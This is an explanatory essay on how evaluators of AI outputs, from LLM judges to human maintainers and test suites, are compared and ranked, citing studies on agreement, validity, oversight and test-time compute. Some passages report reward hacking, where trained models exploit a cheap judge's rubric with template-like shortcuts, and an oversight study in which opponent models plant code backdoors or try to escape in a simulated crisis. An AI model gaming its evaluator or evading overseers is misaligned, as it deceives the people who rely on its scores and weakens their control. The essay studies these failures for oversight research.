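# What Makes One Evaluator of AI Outputs Stronger Than Another

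## What evaluators do and why they are ranked

An evaluator is any person, model, program or group that gives a verdict or score on the output of an AI system. Developers rely on evaluators at nearly every stage of building a model. During training, an evaluator's score can serve as the reward the model learns to increase. Later, benchmark results and decisions about whether a particular answer or piece of code is fit to use depend on evaluators' verdicts. A short program can grade answers to mathematics problems when the correct answer is known. No such program exists for medical advice, essays and much of software, so these are graded by people or by an LLM judge, a large language model prompted or trained to grade the outputs of models.

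Evaluators differ in price as well as quality, and researchers commonly sort them into "weaker" and "stronger". They usually use a cheap evaluator for most of the scoring and keep an expensive one for checks. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used one LLM judge to score every response during training and a second judge, which cost 20 times as much, every 20 training steps. They call the second judge the stronger one.

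### One patch, five evaluators

Suppose a language model writes a patch, a proposed code change, to fix a reported bug. A small LLM judge reads the patch and returns "accept" or "reject" within seconds. A large LLM judge does the same at greater cost. A developer from outside the project spends five minutes on it. A maintainer, who helps decide what goes into the project's code, spends an hour on it and runs the test suite, a set of programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. A panel of several reviewers agrees on a joint verdict. Many people would rank these five evaluators from weakest to strongest in roughly that order but couldn't say what makes one stronger than another.

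An evaluator that accepts or rejects outputs can make two kinds of error. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) distinguishes false rejection, where a judge rejects correct code, from unsafe acceptance, where it accepts code with a bug. The matching measures of success are the true positive rate, the share of good patches an evaluator accepts, and the true negative rate, the share of bad patches it rejects.

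In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 115 real patches at Google that had already passed the test that exposed the bug. For each bug, it used a rubric listing what a correct fix must do. Three human raters, after discussing their disagreements, called 44 of the patches valid and 71 invalid. The judge accepted 41 of the 44 valid patches, a true positive rate of 93%, and rejected 49 of the 71 invalid ones, a true negative rate of 69%. Neither rate is enough to assess a judge on its own, because a judge that accepted every patch would have a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of 0%.

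Both rates depend on which patches the reference evaluator judged to be good. The reference evaluator is the one whose verdicts a study treats as correct (many papers say "gold standard"). Agreement is how often two evaluators give the same verdict, and accuracy is how often an evaluator is right. The Google judge agreed with the raters' consensus on 78% of the patches. That figure is also the judge's accuracy only if the consensus was right.

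Raw agreement also flatters. A reviewer who rejected all 115 patches unread would have matched the consensus 62% of the time, because most of the patches were bad. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each evaluator accepts. For the Google judge, pₒ is 0.78 and pₑ is about 0.49, so κ is 0.57. The reviewer who rejects everything has a κ of zero. The correction can be larger. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human votes, and found that a judge with 85% agreement had a κ of about 0.48.

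People do not always agree well either. When three of the Google authors rated 52 patches, each using their own rubric, their multi-rater kappa was 0.31. Three new raters who shared one carefully revised rubric reached 0.66. The shared rubric made the ratings more consistent, but whether it made them more accurate depends on the rubric's quality. Uncorrected LLM-drafted rubrics sometimes required a close copy of the one known fix, and the judge's true positive rate fell to 66% when it used those drafts. Raters sharing such a rubric could agree closely and still reject good patches.

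Another property is repeatability, which is whether the same output gets the same verdict twice. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know who or what had written any of the patches. They accepted 68% of the human-written ones, so about a third of the original verdicts were reversed. This is a rough test of repeatability, because the second reviewer may not have been the person who merged the patch, and the reviewers lacked their usual automated checks. LLM judges are also inconsistent. In the experiments in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 repeats on average to have a 95% probability of matching the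 verdict from 50 repeats.

An evaluator is valid if its verdicts follow the quality of the output, and even a perfectly repeatable evaluator can fail to be valid. A judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first, for example, will never contradict itself. Norman and colleagues found a milder case in Qwen 3 8B, a small model whose verdicts repeated with a reliability above 0.95. It favored the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a judge unaffected by position.

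*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) splits validity into two conditions. The verdict must stay the same when an edit does not affect quality, and it must change when a small edit does. In a code patch, renaming a variable would test the first condition, and reversing a comparison would test the second. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first condition scored 0.319 on the second.

Test suites raise the same problem. A suite nearly always returns the same result on the same code, yet in the METR study, the share of AI patches that passed the tests was about 24 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers accepted, even after adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Maintainers rejected some patches over style and others because they thought the patch failed to fix the bug or broke something else.

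### Goodhart's law needs a stronger evaluator

*Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces that version through Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern.

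Mathematical treatments assume there is a goal to compare the measure with. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy, and examines how selecting for high M affects G. If the discrepancies are normally distributed, the harm is slight. If large discrepancies are common enough compared with large values of G, the very highest values of M are associated with lower values of G.

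Nobody who trains a model to write patches can observe G, so researchers substitute the score of another evaluator that they regard as stronger. Failure then means over-optimization, in which training or selecting outputs against one evaluator's score raises that score while quality, as measured by a reference evaluator, falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had already described this pattern, and Yang and colleagues report a clear instance. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same responses on a separate benchmark. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%.

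If GPT-4o-mini were the stronger evaluator, the same two curves would describe a model that kept improving and a weaker judge that failed to detect it. The curves alone cannot show which description is right. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their expensive judge is not ground truth. They argue that a fixed bias in either judge would only shift its curve by a constant, and could not make one curve fall while the other rises. That is correct, but as they also acknowledge, a judge's errors could change as the model's style changes. So they also examined which criteria the cheap judge credited too readily and how the responses themselves changed, and found signs of template-like shortcuts. This supports their reading, but it is evidence about the responses that the two scores could not have provided.

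The choice of evaluator can affect how well training works. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using an LLM judge to decide which rubric criteria each answer met, and checked its decisions with a panel of three frontier models. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel far more often, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The judge's and panel's scores also tracked each other closely, so by the panel's measure, training with this judge largely worked.

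Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the trained model with the original. Strong judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges who assessed the response as a whole, without a rubric, preferred the original. The trained model's responses had become more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. Readers who rank the judges with rubrics higher, because their criteria are explicit and checkable, will call the training a success, while readers who rank the other judges higher, because they took in what the rubric left out, will call it reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues take the second view and blame gaps in the rubric. The decline in factual correctness makes that persuasive, but it does mean accepting the verdict of the judges without a rubric over that of the judges with one.

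### "Weak" and "strong" in oversight research

Researchers who study the oversight of AI systems build a ranking of evaluators into their experiments. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. Most work on it tries to make the overseer stronger, for instance by having models criticise each other's answers or argue opposite sides before a human judge. These methods are hard to test, because if the task really is beyond the overseer, nobody can tell whether the method worked.

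Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching" in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed it into an experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, without the experts' help, until they are satisfied they have succeeded. The experts then check the work.

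Bowman and colleagues' own first experiment relaxed the design by using existing answer keys in place of live experts, and one of its two tasks shows how loosely "non-expert" can apply. Participants were weak on this task because they had only five minutes to answer questions about stories of some 5,000 words, which any college-educated reader of English could follow in 15 to 30 minutes. On each task, the researchers also excluded one of the five participants, who had scored far higher than the rest without help (89% against 49% on the stories). Including that person would probably have violated the assumption that the humans lacked something the model could supply. Across the two tasks, the remaining participants, with the model's help, beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36.

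*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the protocol to software. The weak party is a user who knows what a program should do but cannot fully specify it or verify the result, and performance is measured against what expert supervision would have achieved.

Weak-to-strong generalization starts from the same imbalance and leaves the overseer as it is. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, hoping that it would learn the task and not the mistakes. For comparison they trained the same large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the gap that the large model closes:

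performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, plain training recovered about half the performance gap on language tasks, and a modified training objective that rewarded confident predictions recovered nearly 80%. Results were much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. "Weak" in these experiments means a smaller model with lower measured accuracy, which is very different from a capable reader who has run out of time.

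### Orders and criteria

All of these uses assume that the evaluators form a total order, a ranking in which any two items can be compared. A partial order must also be consistent (if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C), but it may leave some pairs with neither item above the other.

The Google judge supplies a small example. Shi and colleagues ran it with different reference material, and these rates follow by arithmetic from their published figures:

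| What the judge had to compare the patch with | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric that people had revised | 93% | 69% |
| Draft rubric, uncorrected | 66% | 73% |
| One known correct patch | 84% | 59% |

Suppose one evaluator ranks above another only if it does at least as well on both rates and better on one. The judge with the revised rubric then ranks above the judge with the known patch. It can't be ranked against the judge with the draft rubric, because it is much better at accepting good patches but slightly worse at rejecting bad ones. (The difference on bad patches is three out of 71, which is too small to rely on.) Overall accuracy would rank all three, but it counts every mistake as equally bad. The Blackwell order is another partial order. It places one information source above another only if the first is at least as useful for every decision, and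 it can rank some pairs that a comparison of the two rates leaves unranked.

In practice people seldom begin from error rates, which require a reference evaluator. They go by something visible about the evaluator, and five such criteria are in use:

- Model ability puts the large LLM judge above the small one.
- Time puts an hour's review above a five-minute one.
- Information and tools put a reviewer who can run the test suite above one who can only read the patch.
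- Expertise puts the maintainer, who knows the project, above the developer from outside it.
- Pooling puts the panel above any one of its members.

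## Ranking by ability: larger and more capable models

The argument for ranking a large LLM judge above a small one is that a judge that can solve a problem can usually tell whether someone else has solved it. To tell whether a patch fixes a bug, a reviewer must understand what went wrong and what the code should do instead, which is most of what it takes to write the fix. A reviewer without that understanding has to rely on length, fluency and tidy comments, all of which a wrong patch can have. If this is right, developers can easily rank judges by giving each one a set of problems with known answers and counting how many it solves.

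In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared how well models judge answers with how well they solve the same questions. They took hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and built 350 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and got no credit if it contradicted itself. Four of the models also tried to solve the questions, and they ranked in the same order as solvers and as judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first at both tasks (65% solved, 64% judged correctly) and Gemini 1.5 Pro came last at both (40% and 47%), although the two models in between were almost level as judges.

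### Size, training compute and measured ability

People who call one model "larger" or "more capable" than another may mean its parameter count, its training compute or its measured ability. Parameter count is the number of adjustable values in the model. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training. It grows with both the parameter count and the amount of training data, so a small model trained for long enough can use more compute than a larger one. Measured ability is how well the model does on tests. The argument above is about measured ability, and the other two are stand-ins for it.

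A model's size can be a misleading guide to its ability. On one set of hard maths problems in *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-32B solved about 60%, while the older Qwen2.5-72B, with more than twice as many parameters, solved about 40%. Size is also not straightforward to measure, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, has 397 billion parameters but uses 17 billion for each piece of text it processes. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) therefore cautions against comparing total counts across different designs. The six models it tested as judges had to decide which of two medical exam questions was harder, and their accuracy did not rise steadily with size.

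Size is a better guide within one family of models, whose members share much of their design and training. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, gave 16 small judges a question, the correct answer and another model's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judges choose between two responses and compared the choices with existing labels, many of which record preferences. In both studies, as in the one by Tan and colleagues, larger members of a family did better:

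| Source | Judges, smallest to largest | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 with 8B, 70B and 405B parameters | 41%, 52%, 57% |
| Laddha and colleagues (one-word verdicts) | Qwen3 with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B | 68%, 84%, 88%, 89%, 90% |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen3.5 with 4B, 9B and 27B | 64%, 67%, 71% |

*AgentV-RL* (2026) reports the same pattern when a judge picks one answer from many. Given 128 candidates for each maths problem, a 0.6B judge picked a correct answer 62% of the time, and a 4B judge from the same family did so 79% of the time. More capable judges also tend to be less biased. Among the eight judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the more accurate ones tended to flip fewer verdicts when the two answers swapped places. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, flipped 32% of its verdicts, and the stronger MiniMax models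 still flipped 12% to 15%.

A larger model is not always the better judge when the models come from different families. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, the 3.8B Phi-4-mini judged 88% of solutions correctly, compared with 87% for Llama 3.1 8B and 77% for Qwen2.5-7B. Training a model specifically to judge can also matter more than size. Tan and colleagues found that an 8B reward model, trained to score answers, chose correctly on 62% of pairs, while the 405B Llama model did so on 57%. Part of that lead may come from the format, since a reward model scores each answer separately and its choice therefore cannot change with the order of the answers. In a cleaner comparison, Cao and colleagues asked each judge to compare responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, and then used a few hundred labels to learn how much weight to give each attribute. This raised the 9B Qwen judge's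 score to 70.8%, the same as the unadapted 27B judge's. On such data, a judge may err because it weighs attributes differently from the people who supplied the labels, and greater ability would not necessarily correct that.

Measured ability also depends on which test supplies the measurement. Phi-4 was the best of the 16 judges at deciding whether solutions were correct, but came ninth at scoring conversations, where the reference scores came from two much larger models. (None of these comparisons covers multi-step agent work, such as the customer-service tasks in tau2-bench, or judges that supply the reward in training.)

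### Easy, medium and hard problems

Zhou and colleagues examined whether the ability to solve problems and the ability to judge answers go together on every kind of problem. They used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o. From 12 benchmarks, they drew 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 problems that require reasoning about ordinary language, all with known answers. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and its share of correct attempts, called the pass rate, measured its ability. A problem's average pass rate across models measured how easy it was.

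All 15 models then judged one another's answers and their own. For each problem, the researchers drew eight of a model's 64 attempts, four correct and four wrong where possible. The judge received the problem and the attempt, but not the known answer, and wrote out its reasoning before returning "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers compared these verdicts with the known answers and scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of its true positive and true negative rates.

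Across all problems, models that were better at solving were also better at judging, and in maths and knowledge the relationship was nearly linear. The linear relationship was also strong on problems of medium difficulty (an average pass rate of 40% to 50%), with correlations above 0.9.

On hard problems, with pass rates of 10% to 30%, extra ability soon stopped helping. Balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65 in maths and barely rose in the other two areas. Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B were some 20 percentage points apart at solving one group of hard maths problems, but nearly identical at judging answers to them. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that models must reach a threshold of ability before they can judge reliably, and even the best of their models solved too few of these problems to reach it. If so, the plateau should move to harder problems as models improve, and these results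 are a poor guide to where it lies for the models of late 2026.

On easy problems, better solvers were still better judges below a pass rate of about 90%, so Zhou and colleagues' description of the relationship as saturated, or flat, fits only the models that solved nearly everything. Those models still differed as judges, but their solving scores no longer separated the good judges from the poor ones. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both had pass rates close to 100% on the easiest maths problems, yet their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 0.1. One likely reason is that a model can find the right answer itself and still miss a subtle mistake in someone else's reasoning.

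The difficulty of a problem mostly affected whether judges recognised correct answers. The true positive rate rose steadily as problems got easier, while the true negative rate showed no consistent trend. Two Qwen3 models that reason at length were an exception and improved on both. The judges' written reasoning suggests that this pattern arose because they often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a judge that got the problem wrong would reject a correct solution. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob then moves one back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up the same. GPT-4o calculated 1/5 instead of 1/3 and rejected a correct response from a 3B model. In 39% of its false rejections on hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution.

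This method can even make a judge worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer, so its true positive rate is zero. When another model picks one of the two wrong options at random, the judge rejects it half the time, for a true negative rate of 0.5. The judge's balanced accuracy is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 0.5 on the hardest language problems, some of which had only three options.

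### Stronger generators and the value of a filter

A judge's accuracy also depends on the generator, the model that wrote the answers. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators made errors that were harder to detect. When Qwen2.5-72B judged maths solutions, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones from Llama 3.1 8B and only 17% of the wrong ones from Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake. Weaker generators more often contradicted themselves or made basic arithmetic errors, while stronger ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

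This matters most when a judge acts as a filter, discarding bad answers before anyone uses them. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are correct, TPR the true positive rate and TNR the true negative rate. The judge accepts a share p·TPR of all answers that are correct and a share (1 − p)(1 − TNR) that are wrong. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR))

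Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.4, TPR is 0.9 and TNR is 0.8. Out of 100 answers, 40 are correct, and the judge accepts 36 of them along with 12 of the 60 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore 36/48, or 0.75, a gain of 0.35 over having no judge. Now suppose a stronger generator raises p to 0.7, but its errors are subtler and TNR falls to 0.5. The share rises to 0.81, but the gain is only 0.11. The gain would have fallen to 0.21 even if TNR had stayed at 0.8, because a better generator leaves less to improve. The rest of the decline comes from the judge missing more errors.

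The same formula is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of correct answers to wrong ones. Filtering multiplies the odds by TPR / (1 − TNR), which is 4.5 in the first example and 1.8 in the second. A judge with mediocre balanced accuracy can still raise the odds a lot. One that accepted half of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones would multiply the odds by 10, and would be the better filter wherever more answers are easy to generate.

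Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the gain from filtering "verifier gain" and tested the prediction on 144 pairings of solver and judge. Each solver kept trying until the judge accepted an answer or it reached a limit on attempts, and the prediction became more accurate as that limit rose from three to ten. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows why the number of attempts matters. If s is the share of answers the judge accepts, the probability of getting a correct answer within N attempts is the filtered share above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N. In the first example, that is 0.36 after one attempt, 0.64 after three and almost 0.75 after ten. More attempts cannot raise it past 0.75, because the judge accepts some wrong answers. The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using average rates for a mix of easy and hard problems can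 give badly wrong forecasts.

A good filter can nearly close the gap between a weaker generator and a stronger one. Zhou and colleagues found that Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points on fairly easy maths problems, but by only 2.5 after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. They also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as the filter, and GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy problems, very hard problems and answers from strong generators. In those cases neither filter improved results by more than about 0.1, so the smaller advantage is only limited evidence in favour of small judges.

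Test suites have a similar weakness. In three sets of coding problems, Iyengar found that more wrong programs passed the tests when the generator was stronger. For evaluators that give scores, Iyengar attributes the effect to the cutoff for accepting an answer, which may suit one generator but be too lenient for another. If so, developers could recover some of the lost accuracy by resetting the cutoff, without using a more capable judge.

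A judge's accuracy depends on which model generated the answers, as well as on how strong that model is. Lu and colleagues tested judges on nine sets of problems and found that better solvers were usually more accurate judges. However, better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers when judging their own work or that of models from the same family. Using a judge to filter answers helped most when the generator came from a different family. Tan and colleagues found that two judges swapped rank depending on which of them had written the answers. On pairs written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64% correctly and GPT-4o 57%. On pairs written by Claude, GPT-4o judged 54% correctly and Claude 45%. The design exaggerates this effect because every pair came from a question the generator sometimes got wrong, but a ranking based on either set alone would still have put one judge clearly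 above the other.

### Overseers against opponents

The wrong answers discussed so far were unintentional. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied overseers facing a model that is trying to evade their oversight. It paired many models as overseer and opponent, and gave each model an Elo rating in each role. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of about 91%. The study measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers they prefer.

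They then fitted skill at a particular task, E, to general ability, g:

- E = E₁ when g is below g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ when g is above g₂

Below g₁ a model is too weak to do the task at all, and above g₂ it already does the task as well as possible. Between the two, the slope α is the number of points of task skill that come with each point of general ability. Engels and colleagues saw both plateaus in a simple counting game, for which models wrote programs that played against each other. In four games closer to real oversight, the slopes varied:

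| Game | The overseer's job | Overseer's skill as ability rises | Opponent's skill as ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side after two models argue | Rises | Flat |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | Rises faster | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | Rises | Mostly flat |

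More general ability therefore improves oversight skill a good deal in debate and very little in code inspection. The code result is less alarming than the slopes suggest, because more capable opponents won more often by producing more backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot. This differs from what Zhou and colleagues found for honest mistakes in maths, so the difficulty of catching stronger models may depend on the kind of error. Chatbot Arena votes are also an imperfect measure of ability, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, because the votes partly reflect what people like to read.

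### When checking is easier than solving

The main objection to ranking judges by ability is that checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Few people could work out by hand which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to give 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. A completed Sudoku is also easier to check than to solve. For tasks like these, a weak solver can be an excellent judge, and paying for a more capable one wastes money.

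Judging an answer is easier than producing one only on some tasks. Lu and colleagues found that filtering consistently helped more on mathematical and logical problems than on others. This may be because a judge can check a maths solution step by step, whereas rereading a factual claim does little to help a judge who doesn't already know the fact. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o solved 59% of the maths questions and judged 75% of the maths pairs correctly, but all four models were better at solving coding problems than at judging solutions to them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems and judged 64% of the pairs correctly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 64% and judged 26% correctly.

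These figures come from only 56 maths pairs and 42 coding pairs. Luck also helps judging more than solving, since a judge choosing between two answers will sometimes guess correctly, but a model writing a program almost never will. That may explain part of the advantage for judging in maths, but it makes the coding result more striking.

An easy check also helps only if the judge uses it. GPT-4o could have checked the weaker model's reasoning about the bags of balls step by step, but relied on its own wrong answer instead. Judges that rely on their own answers are limited by their ability to solve the problem, even when a simpler check exists. In coding, the simplest check is often to run the program, but the judges in *JudgeBench* had only the text.

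## Ranking by time, information and tools

The same evaluator ranks higher with more time, more information or better tools. For example, a maintainer who spends an hour on a patch and runs the test suite ranks above the same maintainer glancing at the code for five minutes.

This criterion is attractive because it compares an evaluator with itself. Two models of different sizes also differ in training data, biases and notions of quality, and any of these might explain why one judges better. When one maintainer reviews a patch twice, her knowledge and standards stay the same. In an hour she can do everything she could do in five minutes, and more, so the extra time seems unlikely to make her verdict worse. The comparison also depends less on an outside reference evaluator. If she accepts a patch, sees it crash and changes her mind, she herself considers the second verdict better.

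The criterion leaves many pairs of evaluators unranked. For example, it does not determine whether an hour of reading is better than five minutes with the test suite, or whether an outsider with an hour is better than a maintainer with five minutes. Where it does apply, a mathematical proof supports it.

### Good's theorem

The British statistician I. J. Good published the proof in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Suppose an evaluator must choose an action a, such as accepting or rejecting a patch, and the payoff U(a) depends on facts the evaluator is unsure of. With no further evidence, the best choice is the action with the highest expected payoff. An evaluator who first observes some evidence x can choose the best action for each possible x. Good showed that

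E[max over a of E(U(a) | x)] ≥ max over a of E(U(a))

The left side is the expected payoff of looking at x first, and the right side is the expected payoff of deciding now. Looking first cannot be worse, because the evaluator could ignore x and do what it would have done without it. Looking first is strictly better if there is any chance that x would make a different action best.

Suppose a reviewer thinks a patch has a 60% chance of being good. Accepting a good patch gains 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 2, and rejecting scores 0. Accepting the patch now has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the reviewer should reject it. If 95% of good patches and 30% of bad ones pass the test suite, accepting the patch only if it passes has an expected score of 0.57 − 0.24 = 0.33. If 90% of bad patches passed, the same policy would have an expected score of 0.57 − 0.72 = −0.15. The reviewer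 would then do better to reject the patch whatever the result, so having the test suite would neither raise nor lower the expected score.

The assumptions of this proof don't hold for real evaluators, who need time and attention to examine evidence and may misjudge what it means. The theorem is about the payoff an evaluator expects based on its own probabilities, which can be wrong. A reviewer who believes that 30% of bad patches pass the test suite, when 90% do, will accept patches that pass and lose 0.15 points on average. Without the test suite, this reviewer would have rejected the patches and lost nothing.

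The proof also assumes that the evaluator can ignore useless evidence. People find it hard to forget a colleague's opinion, and any text in an LLM judge's prompt can affect its verdict. Finally, someone who wants a particular verdict may have selected the evidence, and a real evaluator, unlike an ideal one, may not allow for that.

### More time to think

For an LLM judge, time means computation, which depends on how much it writes before giving a verdict and how often it repeats the work. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests reasoning judges, which write out their reasoning before their verdict. It uses ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to maths problems in which people have marked the first mistake, if there is one. The four rows below give F1 scores for the same 32B judge. F1 falls when a judge misses a mistake, puts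 it in the wrong place or reports one that isn't there.

| How the judge worked | F1 |
|---|---|
| Read the whole solution once | 75.5 |
| Read the whole solution eight times and took a majority vote | 77.8 |
| Checked each step separately | 78.6 |
| Checked each step separately, eight times, and took a majority vote | 82.8 |

A 72B model trained to find such mistakes, which gives its verdicts without written reasoning, scored 78.3. Extra computation therefore made up for a smaller model and a lack of special training. Reasoning judges that picked the best of eight answers also got results at least as good as conventional scoring models that picked from 64, with a similar or smaller amount of computation.

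Checking each step raised the 32B judge's score from 67.7 to 75.0 on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets, but lowered it from 83.9 to 80.3 on GSM8K, the easiest. Judges were also stricter when they checked each step than when they judged the solution as a whole. The solutions they accepted were more likely to be correct, but they rejected more correct ones.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared judges with and without written reasoning and found that written reasoning helped most on tasks that require a lot of reasoning. Larger models had less room to improve because they already judged well without it.

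Extra computation can stop helping quite early. *PlaylistEval* (2026) tested judges that work from very long videos. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite judged 51.7% of cases correctly on its minimal reasoning setting, 59.2% on low and 59.7% on high, even though the high setting produced almost twice as much text as the low one. Giving the judge tools added little more. The main difficulty was finding the relevant moment in the video, and longer reasoning did little to help with that.

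Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, offer a more general explanation of such plateaus. They had two fairly small models write 128 solutions to each problem and then repeatedly score their own work to choose one. Suppose a judge ranks a certain wrong solution above a certain correct one with probability p. This error rate splits into two parts:

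p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is squared bias and the second is variance, which measures how much the ranking changes between repeats. Averaging over more repeats reduces variance but not bias. For example, a majority vote over many repeats will nearly always be right about a pair that the judge gets wrong 30% of the time, but nearly always wrong about a pair that it gets wrong 70% of the time.

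Buvanesh and colleagues found that variance generally kept falling as they used more computation, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. They estimate that with enough computation, bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error. Even their best method, which scored solutions in random groups of four, picked a correct solution 14.3 percentage points less often, on average, than a perfect judge would. It improved on earlier methods by 2 to 7 points in maths and puzzles, so how a judge uses computation matters as well as how much it uses. Larger models might level off at a higher accuracy, but repeated judging would still do little to correct their consistent mistakes.

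Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) allowed two 32B models up to 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to solve competition maths problems. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then declined. The paper tested solving rather than judging, but Zhou and colleagues' judges often solved the problem themselves, and the accuracy of such judges might decline in the same way. This is a separate question from whether more reasoning protects a judge whose scores are used as a training reward.

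There is less evidence about people. QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories, and its creators reported in 2022 that people under tight time limits could answer only about half of the questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports that people with access to the text scored 89% on the hard questions, which most of the rushed readers had got wrong. Choosing questions that rushed readers got wrong exaggerates the benefit of time, but the benefit is clearly large when the answer is in the text and the reader only has to find it.

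Extra time in conversation with a model is less obviously useful. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. On the factual questions, participants who reached the right answer had taken an average of 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those who reached the wrong one. Participants were most accurate when they took no turns. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that talking to the model made people less accurate. Recchia and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits these results, which is that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model working alone, even if nobody checks the model's reasoning.

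### More information

The correct answer is the most useful information an evaluator can have. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, measured how much it helps. For each of 1,500 questions, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters rated one correct and one wrong answer on a scale from 1 to 5, once without the correct answer in the prompt and once with it.

| | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
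|---|---|---|
| Average rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Average rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Gap between the two | 1.59 | 3.30 |
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |

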